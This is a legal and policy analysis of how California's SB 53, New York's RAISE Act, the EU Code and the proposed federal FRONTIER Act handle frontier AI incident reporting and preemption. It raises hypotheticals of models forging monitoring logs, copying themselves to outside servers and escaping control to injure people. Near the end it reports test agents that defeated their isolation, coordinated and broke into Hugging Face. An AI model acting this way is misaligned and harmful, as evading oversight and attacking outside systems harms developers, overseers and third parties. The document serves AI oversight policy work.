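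Lehane's second argument was that national bodies can run tests that "a state simply cannot do", including tests that need sensitive information or national-security expertise. This is a good reason for companies to work with those bodies, but it has little bearing on incident reporting, because a developer can tell Cal OES that its model has injured someone without help from a state laboratory. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) similarly argues that California should not run its own tests involving classified biological threats but can require companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents.

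The same essay argued that OpenAI was calling its request harmonisation but asking for substitution, which would let companies comply with one government's framework instead of another's. Harmonisation would align definitions and cut paperwork while leaving each government able to enforce its own rules. The essay attributes several sentences to the letter that do not appear in it, but this criticism fits the request Lehane actually made.

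Its objection that the EU Code is voluntary is less convincing as a reason to accept only federal documents. The clauses already accept voluntary federal guidance and make it binding on developers that declare their intent to comply, and a legislature could treat the EU Code the same way. The AI Act itself is binding and requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents whether or not they have signed the Code.

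States would find a European standard harder to enforce. The AI Office would receive the reports and decide whether a company had met its European duties. A state attorney general could still sue over a missed deadline, but might need evidence held in Brussels and would have to persuade an American court of what a European document meant. The EU could rewrite the Code without consulting either state, though a state could designate a dated version, as it could with federal documents.

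A federal agency is also better placed than the EU's AI Office to act on a report. In SB 53's findings, the legislature says that reporting lets the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when dangerous capabilities emerge. If a model disables a hospital in Fresno, a federal agency can send people to help, while the AI Office has no comparable role in California. The AI Office might pass the information on, but the state could not require it to.

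A copy requirement like New York's would solve much of this problem, because the state would receive the European report at the same time as the AI Office. But the developer would still be sending the state a report, so it would avoid only a short form and a separate deadline, while the state would have to follow and interpret a foreign standard. For incident reporting, that seems a poor trade for the state. The case for recognition would be stronger for a duty that took months of work to meet.

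### Would the EU Code pass the states' test?

The EU Code would probably fail both states' equivalence tests even if the clauses allowed foreign documents. Its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, sets deadlines that vary by type of harm and normally run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report under the EU Code | Within California's 15 days? | Within New York's 72 hours? |
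|---|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Yes | Yes |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Yes | No |
| A person's death | 10 days | Yes | No |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Yes | No |

New York could not easily call the Code's deadlines equivalent to its own. If a model escaped its operators' control and killed someone without disrupting critical infrastructure, the Code would allow ten days to report it, while New York requires a report within three days.

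The Code compares better with California's ordinary deadline, but it has no general counterpart to the 24-hour notice of imminent danger and no separate category for a model that deceives its developer. If a model forged monitoring logs and copied itself to outside servers, the incident would probably fall under the Code's cybersecurity category, which includes a model's removal of its own weights. Forging the logs alone might not be covered, even if the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

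The Code also leaves a smaller gap for minor injuries. Both states require a report when loss of control causes any "bodily injury", while the Code refers to serious harm to a person's health. A robot that escaped its operators' control and broke someone's finger might therefore trigger a report under both state laws but not under the Code.

In other respects the Code requires more than the states do. It covers thefts of model weights even when nobody is hurt. It also requires progress reports at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, whereas the states only allow developers to amend their reports. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection notes that the AI Act's default threshold for the most powerful models is 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of the states' threshold. But the Act generally applies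 to models on the European market, so the state laws, but not the Act, could cover a developer that had only begun training a model.

The test requires only substantial equivalence, so California could overlook some of these differences, but the missing emergency notice and the gap on deception would be hard to ignore. If California adopted the proposed 48-hour deadline, only the Code's deadline for critical infrastructure incidents would still be short enough.

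### One incident in two states

California and New York do not recognise each other's reports either, because neither clause lets an agency designate another state's statute. Cal OES and DIGIT could not designate Illinois's SB 315, for example, no matter how closely its terms matched those of SB 53 or the RAISE Act. If Illinois chose to give credit for compliance with laws elsewhere, that would affect only the duties Illinois imposes.

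In a hypothetical example, a San Francisco company offers a frontier model in both states. At 9 a.m. on 5 April 2027, it learns facts that support a reasonable belief that the model escaped its operators' control and injured a warehouse worker in Albany. Nobody is still in danger. The company reports to DIGIT on 7 April, and DIGIT forwards the report to Cal OES the next day. On 9 April, the company confirms what happened.

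If California's period starts on confirmation, the company has until 24 April to report to Cal OES. If it misses that date, it violates SB 53, even though Cal OES has had a copy of the New York report for more than two weeks. The forwarded copy might persuade California's Attorney General to seek a small penalty or none, but it does not replace the company's own report.

The company probably could not avoid SB 53 because of where the injury occurred. The law covers any critical safety incident involving one of a developer's frontier models, without saying where the harm must occur. Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state, but a company that builds and runs its model in San Francisco would struggle to rely on that presumption. New York's law would not cover a model trained and used entirely in California, so the company would report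 an incident involving that model only to Cal OES, unless a third state also required a report.

The two states could also receive different accounts of the same event. Suppose the investigation finds on 9 April that another company's model caused the injury. The San Francisco company was right to report to DIGIT, because it had a reasonable belief at the time, and it can amend that report. It probably never had to report to Cal OES, because it never discovered a critical safety incident involving its own model.

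If each state applied its own equivalence test to the other's law, only California could currently recognize the other's reports. New York's law covers the same four kinds of incident as California's and has a shorter deadline, so a report that met New York's rules would normally meet California's. A report filed on California's timetable could reach New York 12 days late. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists the shorter deadline among the protections that go beyond California's, and New York would have given up that protection by accepting California's timetable.

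California had less reason to consider recognising other states' laws when it wrote its clause, because the RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature but was still awaiting Governor Hochul's decision. If California now adopts a 48-hour deadline, its reporting period will be shorter than New York's. New York's period could still start earlier, so neither state's reports would always be due first.

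Cal OES and DIGIT could reduce the duplication without a change to either statute. Both must collect the same four pieces of information on their forms, so they could agree on a common form or build a shared portal that sends each filing to both agencies. A developer that filed once, by the earlier deadline, would then meet both laws' reporting requirements.

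## What would a federal AI statute do to the clauses?

A federal AI statute could finally give Cal OES and DIGIT a reporting standard to designate. It could also make the equivalence clauses moot by displacing the state reporting duties.

The leading bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. In September, the bill was before two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since its introduction. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

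### Would the bill's reporting duty pass the states' tests?

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a frontier developer would report critical safety incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The act's definition of an incident closely follows the state laws, but it does not require death or injury for stolen weights or loss of control to count.

| Point | FRONTIER Act | Compared with California | Compared with New York |
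|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Same | Same |
| Which events | The states' four kinds, but theft of weights and loss of control count even if nobody is hurt | Broader | Broader |
| Ordinary deadline | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Stricter | About the same |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours, to a law enforcement agency | About the same | About the same |
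| Contents | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, any link to internal use, and anything the Under Secretary adds | About the same | About the same |

If Congress enacted this text, it would probably meet both equivalence conditions. Its purpose is federal oversight of frontier AI, and its main duties concern catastrophic risk, so it should meet the purpose condition. The reporting condition is harder to meet in three places.

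The 72-hour duty applies "except as provided" in the paragraph on emergencies, so a developer could argue that it has to report an imminently dangerous incident only to the police, not to the Under Secretary. On that reading, developers would not have to report the most dangerous incidents to any AI regulator. Congress probably did not intend that, but a state agency would want the point settled before it designated the law.

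The bill also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The state definitions have no such limit, so a model still in training might fall under the state laws but not the federal one. Courts usually read references to interstate commerce broadly, so the gap is small.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If the threshold rose from 10^26 operations to 10^27, some developers would have to report to the states but not to the federal government. Cal OES and DIGIT would have to decide whether the federal standard still covered enough companies.

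If California adopted its proposed 48-hour deadline, Cal OES would also have to decide whether the federal bill's broader coverage could make up for its longer deadline.

### What does section 9(b) displace?

Section 9(b) would bar states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for third-party auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. Incident reporting includes reports to any government body about stolen weights or loss of control over a deployed model. States could still enforce generally applicable laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set rules for their own purchases.

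The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, puts no time limit on this preemption. The three-year term that often appears in press coverage comes from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). That draft would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (Hendrix, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The sponsors narrowed the preemption before they introduced the FRONTIER Act. The confusion persisted at a panel on 1 December, where Utah state representative Doug Fiefia criticised a three-year provision in the "Frontier AI Act" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

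The bill does not define "new", and the fate of SB 53 and the RAISE Act depends on that word.

A "new" obligation could mean one that a state created after the federal law took effect. Both state reporting duties will be in force from January 2027, so under this reading a federal law enacted after that would leave them in place. It might still block later changes. If California moved to a 48-hour deadline after Congress acted, a developer could argue that the shorter deadline was a new obligation and that only the 15-day one survived.

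An obligation could instead count as new if it adds to what the FRONTIER Act already requires of the developer. A duty to file a report with Cal OES would add to the duty to file one with the Under Secretary, even if the two reports were identical, so both state duties would be preempted.

The equivalence clauses would give the states a partial answer to that argument. A developer that declared its intent to follow the federal law would owe California no incident report beyond the federal one, so California could say that its reporting duty added nothing. But California could say this only after Cal OES had designated the federal law, and New York would find it harder to say because DIGIT must receive a copy.

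The sponsors evidently meant to displace the existing laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 9 as aimed at "closely related State frontier-safety statutes" and gives SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples. Her office also told Saxena that the bill would federalize those three states' frontier safety laws. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office spoke of preventing "a patchwork of state regulations", which would require displacing at least some of the current state rules.

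However, Congress votes on a bill's text, not on its sponsors' summary, and "new" is an odd word for laws already in force. The ban covers enforcing state laws as well as adopting them, but that doesn't settle which laws are "new", because a state can also enforce a law it adopts later. The reading based on time fits the wording better, though the one based on federal duties is closer to the purpose. A developer that stopped reporting to a state based on section 9(b) alone would be taking a real risk.

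The bill could also create a gap in incident reporting. Section 9 has no delayed effective date, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up the system through which developers must report. If section 9(b) displaced the state duties immediately, developers could go almost six months without a working system for ordinary incident reports. During that time, only the 24-hour notice to law enforcement would clearly apply. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, asked the sponsors to keep state laws in place until the federal replacements were ready, according to *What They're Saying*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

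### Trahan's plan for a floor

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would replace section 9(b) with floor preemption, which would override state laws weaker than the federal one but keep more protective ones in force. She had not released the full text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), and appears not to have done so by 2 December.

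Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan might go ahead without him. Trahan's version would also widen incident reporting, which could again change the comparison with the state laws.

### Three possible outcomes

If Congress displaced the state reporting duties, the clauses would have no effect, because a developer does not need to be deemed compliant with a duty the state can no longer enforce. Cal OES and DIGIT would stop receiving mandatory incident reports, and neither legislature could shorten the reporting deadline.

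States would still have a role under the introduced bill. A state attorney general could opt in to receive the federal reports and could sue for federal penalties. The penalties go up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts separately, so a report ten days late could cost up to $10 million. Unlike the state penalties, they would also apply to frontier developers with revenue below $500 million. However, the opt-in depends on regulations that the Under Secretary "may" write but does not have to.

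**If Congress set a floor,** only state duties more protective than the federal one would survive. California's 15-day deadline would be hard to defend as more protective than a 72-hour federal deadline that covered more events. New York's deadline would match the federal one, so its best argument might be that its law requires notice to a second government. If California adopted a 48-hour deadline, its duty would be stricter than the federal one on timing but would still cover fewer events unless lawmakers also widened the definition of an incident.

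If a state duty survived because it was stricter than the federal one, the equivalence clause could prevent double filing only if the state duty was just slightly stricter. The clause applies only when the federal standard is substantially equivalent to the state's, or stricter. A 48-hour state deadline and a 72-hour federal one might be close enough, but with a 24-hour state deadline and a 15-day federal one, developers would have to file twice.

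**If Congress says nothing about preemption,** the state duties would normally continue alongside the federal one. A court can still find that a federal law displaces state law, for example when a company cannot obey both, but a developer can easily send similar reports to three governments. The equivalence clauses would then be the main way to avoid duplicate reports.

Suppose the federal duty is in force and a developer learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March 2028 that its AI agent has escaped its operators' control and injured a patient. Nobody is still in danger. The developer must report to the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on 4 March in every case, but its state duties would differ.

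| What Congress does | Cal OES | DIGIT |
|---|---|---|
| Displaces state reporting duties | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sets a floor, with state rules as they now stand | Probably nothing | Unclear, because the two deadlines match |
| Sets a floor, after California adopts a 48-hour deadline | Report by 9 a.m. on 3 March if the state duty survives, or nothing after designation and declaration | Unclear |
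| Includes no preemption provision | Report by 16 March, or nothing after designation and declaration | Report by 9 a.m. on 4 March, or a copy of the federal report after designation and declaration |

### Who would compare the rules?

Under the equivalence clauses, a state agency decides whether the federal rule is strict enough. If a federal statute set a floor instead, someone would have to decide whether the state rule is more protective. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed who would make that decision among the questions still open.

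Without a special procedure, a court would usually decide whether a state rule is "more protective" than the federal one. A developer could sue to block the state rule, or stop reporting and argue preemption if the state sued. Congress could instead give the first decision to the Under Secretary, or define "more protective" in enough detail to leave little room for dispute. Federal medical-privacy rules, for example, preserve "more stringent" state privacy laws and define that phrase.

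A designation is a published regulation, so a developer knows in advance that it can rely on the federal standard. A floor takes effect without any state decision, so the developer bears the uncertainty about whether the floor has displaced a state duty, and may face a penalty for wrongly assuming that it has. Where a designation is available, a cautious developer could make a declaration of intent even if it thought the state duty no longer applied.

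The two decisions could also affect each other. If Cal OES designated a federal rule because it was stricter than California's, a developer could quote that finding in court as evidence that California's rule was not more protective. To avoid this, Cal OES could say that the federal rule was slightly weaker but still substantially equivalent, which would support both the designation and the survival of the state duty.

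### Can a state penalise a breach of a federal standard?

A developer that declares that it will follow a binding federal rule and then breaks it also violates state law, but it might argue that only the federal government can punish the violation. No court appears to have ruled on this argument for either clause, but two Supreme Court cases about medical devices are relevant to it.

In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a Florida woman sued the manufacturer of her pacemaker after the device failed. Federal law barred states from imposing device requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held that Florida could still allow damages for breach of state duties that paralleled the federal requirements. All nine justices accepted that point, though they disagreed about other parts of the case.

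In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), people who said bone screws had injured them sued a consultant, claiming it had lied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get the screws onto the market. The Court ruled against them. It called the relationship between a federal agency and a company it regulates "inherently federal in character" and said the FDA needed freedom to decide how to respond to fraud. It added that state lawsuits could push companies to flood the agency with information it did not want. The Court distinguished *Lohr* because the manufacturer there owed a duty of care under state law, while the claims in *Buckman* existed only because of the federal approval process.

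A state could rely on *Lohr* to argue that it was enforcing its own reporting duty and had merely let the developer choose the federal standard as the measure. The state would be adding a remedy but no new requirement, and the developer would have accepted the arrangement voluntarily. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Court allowed Kansas to prosecute people for using other people's Social Security numbers on tax forms and held that overlap with federal criminal law did not by itself displace the state's law.

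A developer would answer that a duty to report to a federal agency creates the kind of relationship that *Buckman* protects. It could also cite *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), in which the Court stopped Wisconsin from refusing to buy from companies that had repeatedly broken federal labour law. Congress had created its own remedies for those violations, and the state could not add another. Fear of a state penalty might also lead developers to file hasty or excessive federal reports.

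The outcome may depend on whether the developer reported to the state. If it missed the federal deadline and never told Cal OES about the incident, California could argue that deemed compliance had failed and that the developer had not met its ordinary state duty. That claim would resemble *Lohr*. If the developer missed the federal deadline but reported to Cal OES within 15 days, it would have violated only the federal requirement, and the case for a state penalty would be much weaker.

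Penalties for departing from voluntary federal guidance are easier to defend, because no federal agency enforces the guidance and so a state lawsuit cannot interfere with an agency's enforcement choices. New York's copy requirement is also easier to defend than a penalty for filing the federal report late, because companies owe the copy to a state agency.

The FRONTIER Act's enforcement provisions help both sides. By letting state attorneys general sue, Congress would show that it did not want only federal officials to enforce the law. But the bill requires a state to notify the US Attorney General, normally before it sues, and it pauses the state's case if the US Attorney General brings one over the same violation. A separate penalty under SB 53 or the RAISE Act would avoid those limits and could make a developer pay twice for one late report. If the bill passed with these provisions, a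 state that wanted to punish a late federal report would be safer suing under the federal law.

### Newsom, CCIA and EPIC

In his signing message for SB 53, Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted national standards at least as protective as the bill, the state would need to take further action to align the two and spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. The equivalence clause could do that for incident reports, but aligning the framework and transparency duties would require new California legislation or preemption by Congress.

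Matt Schruers, president of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, told the December panel that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the aim was a harmonised national approach, Keith reported. He argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most. That argument has limited force against SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since few small businesses train models with more than 10^26 operations. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast noted. It covers state AI laws in general, so it is little help in working out the cost of filing an incident report twice.

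The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, wants Congress to build on the strongest state laws. Its director, Alan Butler, told the same panel that a national law should match their protections and leave direct conflicts to ordinary preemption rules. EPIC also says the president cannot displace state law by executive order, and has opposed the December 2025 order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

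The equivalence clauses would matter more under Butler's approach than under Schruers's. If Congress matched the strictest state reporting rule and left the state laws in place, Cal OES and DIGIT would have a strong federal standard to designate. A developer could then meet its reporting duties in both states with one report and a copy for New York. CCIA's members would still depend on each agency's willingness to designate the standard, which they would not under a single national rule.

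## Do the clauses bring the rules together or leave gaps?

The clauses could bring the states' incident-reporting rules together, but only once a suitable federal standard exists and each state has designated it. Even then, the laws' other duties would stay separate. The most serious gap is that California could stop receiving reports of some incidents. New York's copy requirement mostly closes that gap there.

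### One federal report for several states

If Congress created a federal reporting duty and left the state laws in place, a developer covered by the laws of California, New York and Illinois would have to report the same incident to four governments. If all three states designated the federal standard and the developer declared in each state its intent to comply through it, one federal report would satisfy all three state duties, though the developer would also have to send New York a copy. Law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds that the equivalence clauses in the three laws share a basic structure.

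The states would also keep a minimum standard. If a federal rule gave developers 60 days to report an incident, neither Cal OES nor DIGIT could reasonably designate it, and developers would keep reporting to both states. If Congress had instead preempted the state duties, the weaker federal rule would replace them.

The California and New York clauses are worded almost identically, which should make it easier for the two states to make matching designations. If Cal OES had already published its reasons for designating a standard, DIGIT could reuse much of that analysis and concentrate on the deadline.

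A federal law that is silent on preemption can still displace a state law that obstructs it. Morrison Foerster suggests that the clauses make a court less likely to find such obstruction, since a developer can comply with state law by following federal rules. But this works only if the states use their clauses. If Cal OES refused to designate a strict federal rule, a developer could cite the refusal as evidence that California was obstructing federal policy.

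That discretion is also the clauses' main weakness for anyone who wants a single national rule. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on a Senate proposal, Londono (2026) argues that a federal framework must be a "unifying, preemptive statute" because a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. For incident reporting alone, though, a refusal adds little work, since the developer only has to file another short form and track another deadline.

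### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

States can also align their rules without a federal standard by copying each other's laws. In July 2026, Lehane called this "reverse federalism" and argued that it could create a de facto national standard. He named three core elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reporting of serious incidents, and independent audits. He thought a federal law would then be easier to pass because Congress could build on what the states had already agreed on.

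The three state laws only partly fit this description. All of them require frameworks and incident reports, but only Illinois's requires independent audits of developers, and New York's reporting deadline is much shorter than California's. Nathan Calvin, who has followed OpenAI's dealings with SB 53, also doubted that the idea was new, saying it seemed "kinda like normal federalism", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

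If New York had copied California's 15-day deadline, developers would have had one deadline but still two reports to file. An equivalence clause can reduce the number of reports, but only if there is a federal standard to recognise. Each additional state that copies the law also adds a report. Utah representative Doug Fiefia plans to bring back a bill that would require AI companies to report incidents, according to Keith. If it passed without an equivalence clause, developers covered by it would have to report to Utah even if they followed a federal standard elsewhere.

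Researchers disagree about how the laws came to be so similar. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says the California, New York and Illinois laws appear to be "an intentionally coordinated set". *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts more weight on shared influences, noting that many of the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups worked on the state bills and on the EU Code of Practice. It also suggests that the final, less controversial version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills elsewhere moving in the same direction once California had settled on it.

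CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks, though it does not discuss the equivalence clauses. It found the most agreement on safety frameworks, publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Many of the nine also require incident reports, but with "significant disagreement on the details of implementation", especially deadlines. CSIS recommends deadlines that vary with the severity of the harm. California and New York therefore apply their clauses to incident reporting, on which governments differ more than they do on safety frameworks. A federal standard could do more good there, but it is also less likely to satisfy every state.

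The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also treats the three state laws as a group built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That supports the approach the states share, and would equally support a federal law that took the same approach and displaced theirs. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has said that his law would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

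### Reports that California would no longer receive

SB 53 does not require developers to send Cal OES a copy of the incident reports they file with a federal agency, so Cal OES may never learn of those incidents. They would then be missing from the yearly summary that Cal OES sends lawmakers. California Agency Reports lists that summary with no end date.

One company's choice could make a visible difference because the law covers so few companies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI. The true number is probably higher, since companies do not always disclose how much computing power they use. Suppose four developers each have one incident in 2028, and three have declared that they will follow a federal standard. Cal OES's next summary might cover only one incident, and lawmakers could mistake a change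 in where companies file reports for an improvement in safety.

If an equivalence clause let developers report incidents to a federal agency instead of California, it would undermine one of the main reasons for SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way of generating evidence about AI risks for future policy, and says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. The federal agency would still have the reports, but California's lawmakers could not rely on getting them.

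New York's copy requirement avoids this problem. California could ask DIGIT for the copies without changing its own law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel. Cal OES could probably include an incident it learned about this way in its yearly summary, because the summary covers incidents Cal OES has reviewed, however it heard of them.

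But DIGIT would have no copy if the model had no connection with New York or the developer had not declared there, and it could decline to share any copy it did have. Adding New York's copy requirement to SB 53 would be more reliable and would place almost no burden on developers.

### What data-breach laws did

State data-breach laws have had to fit alongside federal rules for years, and California and New York have long treated companies that follow the federal rules as meeting part of the state requirements.

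California Civil Code section 1798.82(e) treats a company covered by HIPAA, the federal health-privacy law, as meeting the state's requirements for the contents of a breach notice if the company complies completely with the federal ones. The company still has to meet every other part of the section. For example, if a health insurer discovers that hackers have taken the records of 2,000 Californians, it can send them a letter that follows the federal content rules. But it normally has to send the letter within California's 30 days, although federal law allows up to 60, and it must give the state Attorney General a sample copy.

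New York's General Business Law section 899-aa goes further by excusing a company from notifying affected people under state law if it has already notified them under HIPAA or certain other rules. The company must still notify the state Attorney General and other state authorities. The section also requires a HIPAA-covered company that reports a breach to the federal health department to notify the Attorney General within five business days. This is a close precedent for the RAISE Act's copy requirement, which is stricter because the developer must send both reports at the same time.

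Some evidence suggests that state authorities kept receiving and using breach reports. The California Attorney General's 2016 data-breach report counted 657 breaches reported over the previous four years, about one in six of them in health care, so the state still had a record of breaches in the industry to which it had given partial credit. In New York, Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, an opinion article in favour of the act, argues that the breach law works because the Attorney General has won settlements and lawsuits under the state's data-security rules. Those cases suggest the state enforces the rules, but the article doesn't link any of them to a company that relied on the exception for duplicate notices. No study appears to have measured how much work either provision saved companies.

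The comparison with AI incidents fails in three ways:

- Breach notices go mainly to the people whose data has been taken, so a second letter usually tells them nothing new. An AI incident report goes to a government agency. If a developer does not send one to Cal OES, Cal OES may have no other source.
- Legislators wrote the breach provisions around federal laws that they could read. Under the AI clauses, an agency must first decide whether a federal standard qualifies, and so far it has none to consider.
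- Data breaches are common enough to produce useful statistics even when a few reports are missing. Critical safety incidents should be rare, so a single missing report could change the picture.

The breach laws therefore support New York's version of the clause more than California's. In those laws, both states give companies credit for following a federal rule but make sure a state official still finds out about serious breaches, a safeguard that SB 53 lacks.

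### If the states designate different standards

Cal OES and DIGIT could reach different conclusions about the same federal standard, and a third state makes agreement harder. According to CSIS, Illinois ordinarily gives developers 15 days to report, as California does, and 24 hours if the danger is imminent. A federal rule that allowed 10 days might therefore be strict enough for California and Illinois but not for New York.

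This would create more work for developers without reducing public protection, because a developer that could not use the federal standard in New York would still report to DIGIT under the ordinary rule.

The differences should shrink if federal officials write their rule to meet the strictest state's requirements. A rule could qualify in all three states if it required reports within 48 hours of a developer's reasonable belief, covered all four kinds of incident and included the emergency notice. It would still qualify in California if the state adopted its proposed 48-hour deadline. The agencies could also consult each other before proposing designations, which neither law requires or prevents.

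### Frameworks, transparency reports and audits

California and New York limit their clauses to incident reports. In Illinois, according to Morrison Foerster, a federal standard could also satisfy the framework and independent-audit requirements.

For frameworks and transparency reports, the omission probably adds little work for companies. A company can write one framework that meets both state laws. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' requirements for these documents as identical, which slightly overstates the match because New York requires more detail. If a federal law required different contents, the company could add a chapter to its framework.

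The case for recognition is stronger for audits, because an outside auditor may need months of work and access to confidential systems. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. If a federal law required an equally demanding audit and Illinois did not recognize it, a company might have to pay two auditors to examine the same safeguards. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require companies only to describe how they use outside assessors, so neither law has an audit requirement that a federal standard could replace. SB 53's clause does not cover California's separate 2026 laws on auditors.

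The California and New York clauses therefore allow federal compliance to count toward the duty that takes the least work to duplicate. A developer that used both clauses would save perhaps a few hours of writing and some legal advice, but most of its compliance work would stay the same. The states have good reason to be cautious, though, because if a federal framework replaced the state one, they might have to rely on federal officials to decide whether a company had kept its safety commitments.

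### If federal officials do not enforce the standard

A federal agency might accept late reports or never check whether developers file them. California or New York could still seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that had declared it would meet the federal deadline and then missed it, unless a court ruled that only the federal government can punish the breach.

The state would first need to know about the breach. DIGIT could learn of a breach from a late copy, but Cal OES could not tell a developer that had no incidents from one that had hidden them.

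California's whistleblower protections could help the state learn of missed federal deadlines. LawAI explains that the state's general labour law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of SB 53 to a government agency. Missing a designated federal deadline violates SB 53, so an employee who knew about it could tell the state Attorney General. The law does not clearly protect contractors, and the state can fine an employer only up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, although the employee can also sue. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, but the copy requirement makes New York less dependent on them.

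A lenient federal interpretation would be harder to deal with than a missed deadline. Suppose a developer asks the federal agency whether a borderline loss of control counts as an incident, and the agency replies in writing that no report is necessary. A state attorney general could argue that the designated text required one, but a court might hesitate to penalise a company for following the advice of the agency that wrote the rule. Cal OES or DIGIT could revoke the designation, which would restore the state duty for later incidents, but revocation would take months.

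### The Hugging Face intrusion

The clauses also cannot fix gaps in the state laws. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber capabilities of AI agents, most of them copies of an unreleased research model. OpenAI had turned off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity and meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. According to Narayan, the agents found a way to communicate, worked together to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI itself disclosed the incident. According to The Next Web, Politico reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules.

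The table compares the attack with the four kinds of critical safety incident, assuming the models were large enough to count as frontier models.

| Kind of incident | What fits | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | The agents broke into another company's systems | Any reported death or injury, or reported theft of a frontier model's weights |
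| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The agents carried out a cyberattack, apparently without meaningful human oversight | Harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion |
| Loss of control, causing death or injury | The agents escaped their test environment | Any reported death or injury |
| Deception of the developer that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | The agents evaded OpenAI's restrictions | Clear evidence that they did so by deceiving OpenAI |

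Physical harm was therefore the main missing element. If the agents had disabled a hospital's equipment and injured one patient, OpenAI would probably have had to report a loss of control.

The hardest question is whether the agents' conduct was deceptive. The exclusion for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply, because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. A regulator could argue that secretly coordinating to get around a developer's controls is deceptive. OpenAI could reply that the agents never misled it, but used a channel it had failed to block. The statute does not define "deceptive techniques", and no state agency appears to have published a ruling on the incident.

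Most of the agents were unreleased models, but that probably did not matter, because SB 53 already covers incidents from internal use. Extending the law to more models in training would not by itself have made this attack reportable.

The same limit carries over to a federal standard, because the equivalence test compares that standard with the state's requirements. If a federal rule copied the state definition word for word and both states designated it, a developer whose agents attacked another company without injuring anyone could comply with both states' laws without reporting the attack to the federal agency, Cal OES or DIGIT.

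A broader federal standard could reach further than state law in both states, but only for developers that chose to use the clauses. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would cover a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so a developer would probably have to report an attack like this one to the federal government. If DIGIT designated that law and the developer declared in New York, DIGIT would receive a copy of a report that the RAISE Act alone does not require. In California, Cal OES would receive nothing, but a developer that had declared there would violate SB 53 if it failed to file the federal report.

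### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web, it wanted developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

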